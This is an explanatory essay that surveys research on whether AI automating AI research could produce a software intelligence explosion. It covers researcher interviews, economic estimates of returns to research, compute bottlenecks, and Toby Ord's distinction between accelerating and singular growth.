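Cotra's milestones do not require a scale of intelligence, but they are difficult to observe. No company will stop all its researchers from working to test whether AI can manage without them, especially when it barely can. Cotra acknowledged that it will not be easy to know when AI reaches adequacy. A company could run a smaller test by giving AI agents a project that no people work on, although the agents would still benefit from people's work elsewhere.

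### What researchers say when asked

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems and what the risks were.

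Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with coding and then gradually takes over research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two people clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but technical reasons to doubt explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned limits on data.

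Fifteen also distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. This is much the same as the distinction between a superhuman researcher and a superhuman coder. Some thought the hard part was recognising good ideas rather than producing them.

These numbers are not a reliable measure of how common these views are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to be interviewed. The team found some of the people it invited by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and others through professional contacts and recommendations. They did not claim to have found a consensus. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give and of the difference in culture between companies and universities. One academic said that raising the subject risked being "derided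 for being a bit of a crackpot".

Field and colleagues also used two definitions of an intelligence explosion. Both describe AI that develops better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. The result is "exponential growth in AI capabilities" in the list of terms for participants, and "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension" in the interview questions. Exponential growth does not fit well with improvements that arrive faster each time. It is also a much weaker claim than explosive growth beyond our comprehension, since METR's time horizon was already growing exponentially when the interviews took place. Neither definition gives a speed, so two people could both say yes even if one expected an explosion lasting weeks and the other expected one lasting decades.

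Numerical estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research can depend on how the question is asked. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Asked how much faster AI would progress overall, they gave answers from 1.5-fold to 20-fold, with an average of about 5-fold. When they estimated the separate benefits, such as fewer failed experiments and better priorities, their answers multiplied together to about 14-fold, almost three times the average overall estimate.

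Larger surveys have similar problems. The 2023 survey of AI researchers described full automation in two ways, and the median forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Researchers also gave very different answers when asked for the chance of an event by a certain year than when asked for the year by which it would have a certain chance. The AI Futures Project concluded that most experts had not thought much about such forecasts and that it should make its own.

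Recent experience somewhat supports that decision. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Progress was faster than experts had expected, and forecasters with excellent records on world events did worse than the experts. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Their record is a reason to take their short-term forecasts seriously, but it covers a period in which people still did much of the research.

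## Whether returns to AI research are high enough for a software explosion

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on guesses about how much faster research would go once AI did it. Economists have tried to estimate this from the history of AI research instead. Most ask whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI does all the research and software improves faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed.

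### The condition for acceleration

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Software quality, A, is how much AI systems can do with a given amount of computing. Research effort, E, is how much labour goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues write the rate of improvement as:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the pace by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage by which a team of constant size improves it each year.

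The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ ÷ A^β.
2. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
3. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, which is A^(λ − β).
4. This rises as software improves if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

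Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2. When software quality doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which doubles the pace of progress. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 1.41, so the growth rate rises by 41%. If β were 2, the increased difficulty would slow progress by a factor of four, and the growth rate would halve with every doubling of software quality. In this equation, software quality becomes infinite in a finite time if r is above 1, which no real process could achieve.

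The most doubtful step is treating research effort as proportional to software quality. This holds exactly if A measures how efficiently an AI runs, but most of the data concern how efficiently developers can train an AI to a given level. Better training produces more capable AI researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one can replace. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably change the world very little.

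### Why harder ideas do not rule out an explosion

Ideas do get harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed much more research to sustain the same rate of progress. AI research has also used up some easy, one-time gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

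This shows that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. If research effort and quality both grow steadily, r is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of effort. The eighteenfold rise in effort behind Moore's law that Thorstad cites is about 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts per chip doubled about 21.5 times over the same period, so r was about 5, even though each doubling took far more effort by the end. No explosion followed, because people still did most of the research.

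The estimated returns to chip research would be lower for labour alone. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's team measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software explosion, the workforce would grow while the stock of chips stayed the same.

### Estimates for AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a case for a software explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research. Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers and make each of them more capable. Eth and Davidson compared how quickly software had improved in several fields with how quickly research effort had grown, and estimated r to be between 1 and 4. Progress would accelerate across that range except at its lower end, which is exactly at the threshold. The argument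 is strong if both the assumption and the estimate hold.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by counting published papers, and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. These studies gave only an average rate over time for each field, so Ho and Whitfill used a statistical method that combines the data with prior assumptions. They chose loose assumptions under which exponential growth was typical.

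They also tried a method based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models needed about a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software quality therefore grew slightly more slowly than research effort.

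| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | Not estimated |

The two methods lead to opposite conclusions for language models. Only the estimate based on papers has an interval entirely above 1, and papers are a poor measure of research at companies that publish little of it.

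Both methods also miss ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models use "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI draws on university research that a count of its staff leaves out. Ho and Whitfill think research effort has grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

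Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. Computing grew rapidly while researchers were improving software, and some improvements work well only with a lot of computing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, r might be lower than in the past. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

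Computer chess has the best data, because the ratings of chess programs provide a yearly record of progress. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho earlier estimated r for chess at 0.83, with a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.12. The central estimate is below 1, but it is weak evidence about language models because chess programs are a narrow part of AI.

### How quickly progress would accelerate

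Chan and colleagues used the estimates from papers to calculate how fast an explosion might be. Averaged across the three fields, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, because 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
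3. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine.
4. Software improvements alone have recently doubled the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months.
5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

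A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, and other models, including Tadepalli's, cap λ at 1. Ho and Whitfill themselves called such values unrealistic. They said the data were too limited to estimate λ and β separately, but hoped the ratio between them was still reasonably accurate. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it does so also depends on the difference between λ and β.

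If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β is about 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17. The table below gives the results for other values of r, all with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement in software before the pace is tenfold | Time until the pace is tenfold |
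|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 1.89 | 72% | 130-fold | 15 months |
| 1 | 1.39 | 82% | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 1 | 1.2 | 89% | A million-fold | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1.07 | 96% | About 2 quadrillion-fold | 7.6 years |

An r just above 1 therefore makes progress accelerate in the equation but would not produce much of an explosion in practice. Software would probably reach physical limits long before it improved 2 quadrillion-fold, and r would fall below 1 as software approached those limits.

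The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train a new model. With λ at 1.40, the ninth doubling lasts about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving an existing model after its initial training, or find ways to train new ones with less computing power. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much either approach could achieve.

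The calculation also omits a jump in the pace of progress that might occur as soon as AI took over the research, which could make the explosion faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If λ is 1, a workforce a thousand times as large would immediately make progress a thousand times as fast.

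That figure can't be taken literally, because the model has no limit on how much research can happen at once. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They describe an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the benefit of extra research depends on how good the software already is. This prevents instant leaps but makes the model harder to fit to data.

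In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that full automation would cause an initial jump in the pace of software progress, with a median estimate of eight times as fast. Their median for r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they assumed that r would gradually fall towards zero as software approached its limits. They concluded that an explosion would more likely than not compress over three years of AI progress into one year, but gave only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

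With a large enough initial jump, progress could be dramatic even if r were below 1. Suppose λ is 1, r is 0.8 and progress starts at eight times its ordinary pace. Progress would slow from the first day, falling to about 1.7 times its pre-automation pace after a year, but AI would have made more than three years of ordinary progress by then. This would not be a software explosion if the term requires self-sustaining acceleration, but governments would have had one year to respond to more than three years of change.

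The initial jump is one of the hardest inputs to estimate. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence, when the estimates behind it were crude. That is a fair warning about the probabilities, but the model still helps separate how large the jump would be from whether progress would speed up afterwards, two questions that people often combine.

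### Whether research would run short of computing

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a fixed number of chips might hold back even an enormous workforce. Ho and Whitfill made a simple correction for this, based on computing's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, so computing made up 59% of the combined amount. Another calculation, which included stock given to staff but counted only researchers' pay, raised the share to about 75%, and they settled on two-thirds.

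If computing contributes two-thirds of research effort and cannot grow, the AI workforce can raise only the other third, so the correction divides r by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the other central estimates also fall below 1. An explosion would require an uncorrected r above 3, and only the interval for language models extends that high.

The correction assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing, though with steadily smaller benefits. If labour is a worse substitute than that, research effort has an upper limit. Davidson considered this case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Under one standard formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. A reader objected that the ratio of labour to computing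 had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a severe bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so if researchers need large experiments and not just computing.

A 30-fold limit would still allow a year of progress in 12 days, at least until ideas became harder to find. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace computing. Davidson's example has a σ of about 0.83. With a σ of 0.5 and the same equal weights on labour and computing, the limit would be only twofold.

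Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four AI companies. They worked out what would have to be true for an explosion at different values of σ:

| Value of σ | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1 after a reduction for computing's share of research |
| Below 1 | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves |

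If ideas got easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible. A σ below 1 would therefore almost rule out an explosion in their model, whatever the value of r.

Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, drawn from OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 to 2024). The data combine staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of the computing each company used. The method looks at how companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If they bought so much more computing that its share of their research spending rose, labour and computing must be fairly easy to substitute for each other.

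Whitfill and Wu analysed these data in two ways. When they treated all research computing alike, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, labour could easily replace computing, so an explosion would be possible. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training run, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of units of computing, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

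The difference arises because training runs have grown enormously. Suppose a company doubles its research computing while its largest training run becomes four times as big. It can then run only half as many full-size experiments. Over the period, a unit of computing became cheaper, but the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The same spending pattern therefore implies easy substitution if researchers need computing, and almost none if they need full-size experiments.

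The data cannot show which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their computing: OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, although their second analysis needed to measure that number. They acknowledged that this estimate could be badly wrong.

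The more hopeful estimate, a σ of 2.58, is also sensitive to the method and data used. Whitfill and Wu report that their results stayed qualitatively similar under several checks, but σ fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently. With data from 2020 onwards only, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be on either side of the threshold.

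Other evidence suggests that scale matters. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reported that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing to find and test. Tadepalli cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who broke down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models grow were responsible for a 2,700-fold gain, and everything else for about 2.6-fold. However, researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might make these predictions much better. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better prediction would change the conditions for an explosion only if it kept improving as software got better.

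One reader of Whitfill and Wu's work argued that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs then double, so the usual condition, r above 1, applies again. Whitfill and Wu assume instead that better software enlarges the training run that the experiments have to imitate, which cancels the gain in experiments. The dispute depends on whether useful experiments must grow in scale with the most advanced models. If tests at last year's scale remain informative, a fixed supply of chips is a much smaller obstacle.

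Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments to test whether returns are high enough. A company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each discovers, or check whether methods invented on small models still work on large ones. Testing at the largest scale would take as much computing as a leading company's training run, so few organisations could do it. A commenter on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* thought it would be more useful to study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples. Neither approach replaces the other, because an AI that could do every task might still lack the computing to test its ideas.

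### When AI can do only part of the research

The condition that r exceed 1 assumes full automation. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, instead asked whether progress could accelerate while AI took over a growing share of research tasks. He objected that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models.

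His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI accomplishes on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Getting better at a task AI could already do therefore counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability.

A software explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the fixed stock of chips is spread across all of them, so the AI workforce does not grow. In the long run, whichever improves too slowly limits the whole process.

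Tadepalli calculated a return for each. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. He estimated that efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On the logarithmic scale he used, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimated it from METR's time horizon in four steps:

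1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46% of this came from better software, and the rest from more computing. Only the software part would continue if the stock of chips stayed fixed.
3. Longer tasks account for a predictable share of working hours in METR's data. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Together with the software share, this means that the human share of the work shrinks at a logarithmic rate of about 1.16 a year, or by roughly two-thirds.
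4. The model requires a rate of only about 0.34 a year, given how quickly research effort has grown and how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Dividing the actual rate by the required one gives about 3.45.

Both returns are above 1, but the efficiency return only barely. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
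|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither return above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warned that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. The 95% intervals were 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. He was more confident in the finding that the efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80% of simulations.

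The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew most slowly, but happened 85% of the time in the fifth where it grew fastest.

That rate comes from four studies with widely differing results. Tadepalli gave half the weight to a study of how quickly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. That study alone would give an efficiency return of about 1.36. He split the other half equally among three studies of training, including the one by Gundlach and colleagues. From that study he used only the 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale, which alone would give a return of about 0.1. The combined return of 1.07 could therefore fall below 1 if the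 studies were weighted differently. It would also fall to about 0.8 if research effort included computing for experiments.

The capability return looks safer, but Tadepalli estimated how working hours are spread across long tasks from only 15 tasks of more than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours. When he included tasks of more than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automated much less of the remaining work, which would lower the capability return to about 1.4. Assuming that no amount of work on one task can make up for a shortage on another would, alone, also lower it to about 1.4. Both changes together would lower it to about 0.5.

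The model also includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments. The simulations therefore don't address Whitfill and Wu's objection, and including computing for experiments could make an explosion less likely. On the other hand, Tadepalli assumes that people always do some of the research. He also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. If such an AI made far better use of every experiment, as the AI Futures Project expects, an explosion would be more likely than his simulations imply.

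## Ord's distinction between faster-than-exponential growth and a singularity

Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion about half the time, but other researchers might not call those results explosions, because three papers from September and October 2026 define the term differently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" as a separate, weaker term. Tadepalli defines an explosion as self-sustaining acceleration driven by software. Chan and colleagues require only that AI compress years of progress into months or less.

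The same events can count as an explosion under one of these definitions but not under another. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, five years of progress would take six months. That would be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by the other two, because progress would not keep accelerating. Now suppose that AI takes ten years to double in capability and that each later doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to about 143 years, at which point capability would be infinite, so this path meets the other two definitions. But the pace would take about 129 years to reach ten times its starting level, so hardly anyone alive at the start would see years of progress compressed into months.

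In August 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined the mathematics of growth that keeps accelerating and growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date. He argued that recent models had merged the two.

### Why the usual equation always reaches infinity

Most models of AI improving AI use some version of this equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the AI's capability, k sets the speed and p is the strength of the feedback. The model of a software explosion in the previous section takes this form once AI does all the research, with p equal to 1 + λ − β.

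If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. These times have a finite sum, so A passes every finite level before some fixed date. Ord calls this "singular growth". In this equation, all growth faster than exponential is singular.

Ord showed that whether faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity depends on the equation. His example of such growth without a singularity is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A grows faster than any exponential. But the doubling times shrink slowly. The hundredth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the tenth, and the thousandth about a tenth as long as the hundredth. The total time therefore grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does, and A is finite at every date.

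The table compares three equations, with k chosen so that all three start at 2 with the same growth rate.

| Years | dA/dt proportional to A | dA/dt proportional to A log A | dA/dt proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 16 | 51 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 256 | Infinite since year 2.08 |
| 5 | 22 | 4.3 billion | |
| 10 | 244 | About 10^308 | |

Growth under A log A never reaches a singularity, but this is little reassurance, because within ten years it exceeds any number that could describe a physical quantity.

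Ord also gave a general test. If dA/dt = f(A), and f(A) is always positive, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if t* is finite. The boundary is very fine, since A log A fails the test and A(log A)^1.01 passes it.

Growth like A log A could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit from each other's discoveries. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, although associated with the technological singularity, found this equation more plausible than a power law. He doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord accepts that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in such equations. Duplicated work or ideas getting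 harder to find could easily push growth out of that range.

This range also explains why Tadepalli could say his results hold for both acceleration and a singularity. His formal definition requires every 1% gain in technology to keep raising the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, which is enough to guarantee a singularity. Under A log A, a 1% gain raises the growth rate by 0.14% when A is 1,000 and by 0.07% when A is a million, and this increase falls towards zero as A grows. Most people would call that self-sustaining acceleration, but it does not meet Tadepalli's definition.

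### How long each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a company builds an AI system, uses it for research and then builds a better one. Ord therefore modelled improvement in separate rounds, each adding f(A) to the existing level.

Suppose A starts at 2, f(A) is A² and every round takes a month. A rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. The continuous version would reach infinity in half a month. With monthly rounds, A stays finite, because there are only finitely many rounds before any date and each adds a finite amount. The doubling time still falls from 19 days in the first round to less than three in the fourth. Doubling times can therefore shrink towards zero without a singularity.

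A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before a fixed date, so the generation time, the length of a round, must itself shrink towards zero. Ord proved that growth in rounds is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum.
- The improvements add up to more than any limit.

Ord used two extreme cases to illustrate that exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it passes 10^600 in just over two years, but there is no singularity because the lengths of the rounds have no finite sum. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A singularity occurs after about 101 years, although A gains only about 100 in the first 64 years. For anyone preparing for AI, the case without a singularity is far more worrying.

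Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, published a simpler example in 1985. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, AI systems take over the research behind faster computers, and successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so that all of them finish within four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips.

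| Doublings completed | Speed (start = 1) | Months elapsed with no minimum | Months elapsed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | About a million | Just under 48 | 61.5 |
| 30 | About a billion | Just under 48 | 71.5 |

The minimum has no effect until the sixth doubling. From then on, growth is exponential, so there is no singularity, but speed still rises a millionfold in just over five years.

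The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that Solomonoff's machines need not double in speed with each generation to finish in a finite time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations finish in about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the series never finishes.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might take seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if nothing else improved. Better pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips takes decades. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, also lists the time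 between generations as a condition for sustained acceleration.

If every round improves AI by the same percentage, Ord expects an explosion to have several phases. AI progress is exponential at first, at human speed. It accelerates as AI takes over the research and shortens the rounds. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually levels off. This could happen well before AI reaches the ultimate limits of intelligence, for example because of limits in neural networks or the available training data.

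Growth can remain faster than exponential even if a minimum generation time makes every round take equally long, as long as each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord's argument is therefore strong evidence against a literal singularity but much weaker evidence against a very fast takeoff.

### What measurements can establish

A growth rate that rises for three months does not show that a singularity is coming. Suppose an AI's score on some measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the score grows about 310-fold in a year and 80-million-fold in two years, but it never becomes infinite. Under the usual equation, by contrast, this acceleration would imply a singularity.

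More data of the same kind would not show whether growth is singular either, because that depends on how hard improvement is at every level of capability, including levels far above any that exist. Early acceleration can fade, and slow early growth can speed up later. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without an assumption about the form of the equation. For the estimates in the previous section, a value of r above 1 is therefore evidence that progress would accelerate if AI took over the research now, but not that it would keep accelerating.

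Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then the acceleration ends. Suppose that training an AI involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and that AI can help improve only one of them. That process could improve greatly, but even if it came to need no computing, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient.

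They also roughly calculated how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents, although it seems to be rising. A figure of 16% would cross their threshold for acceleration, but it would not imply a singularity. The data are also rough, and near a threshold a small error can change the forecast from a fizzle to an explosion.

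Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. A company can measure the length of a training cycle much more easily than it can measure intelligence, though these reports would not settle whether an explosion is coming.

A singularity is useful as a definition because it usually remains a singularity when the scale changes. If capability becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Faster-than-exponential growth can become merely exponential on a different scale, as it does in the A log A example when we measure the logarithm of A. This partly answers the objection, raised against Good's argument, that an explosion on one scale may be steady progress on another.

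The answer fails for scales with an upper limit. If an AI's average time between mistakes rises from 10 hours to 100 and then to 1,000, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from about 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. If the time between mistakes becomes infinite, the success rate reaches 100%. Ord compares this to an apparent singularity at the edge of a black hole, which physicists later found came from their choice of coordinates.

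METR's time horizon has the same problem, since an AI could reach an infinite time horizon without being superintelligent. It might still learn slowly from new examples or have few original ideas. Cunningham and colleagues give the time horizon as one possible measure of capability. On that measure, an AI that became perfectly reliable at routine computer work would meet their definition of an intelligence explosion, even if people were still better at many other things.

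Ord also warns that progress can be dangerous without any singularity or sustained acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, every year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A company's three-month lead would be equivalent to thirty months at that pace. Safety research, careful decisions within companies and public understanding might not speed up nearly as much. Of the three definitions from autumn 2026, only Chan and colleagues' definition covers this case.

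In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

### Growth explosions in economic models

In their 2019 work on AI and growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already made a similar distinction between two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in Ord's singular growth.

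Type I explosions can be slow. In one of their examples, machines do all the work of producing goods, while technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model. Capital then grows at a rate proportional to the level of technology. If that rate starts at 5% a year and technology improves by 2% a year, capital growth takes 35 years to reach 10% and another 35 to reach 20%.

Aghion and his co-authors also used a single equation to examine Good's argument. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that a machine's growth in this equation either fades because of diminishing returns or reaches infinity in finite time because of increasing returns. The equation leaves out Type I explosions for the reason Ord identified.

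*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to an economy with several kinds of research. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help AI software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is enough alone.

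Some of the results are striking:

- If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate.
- Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware research.
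- In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years.

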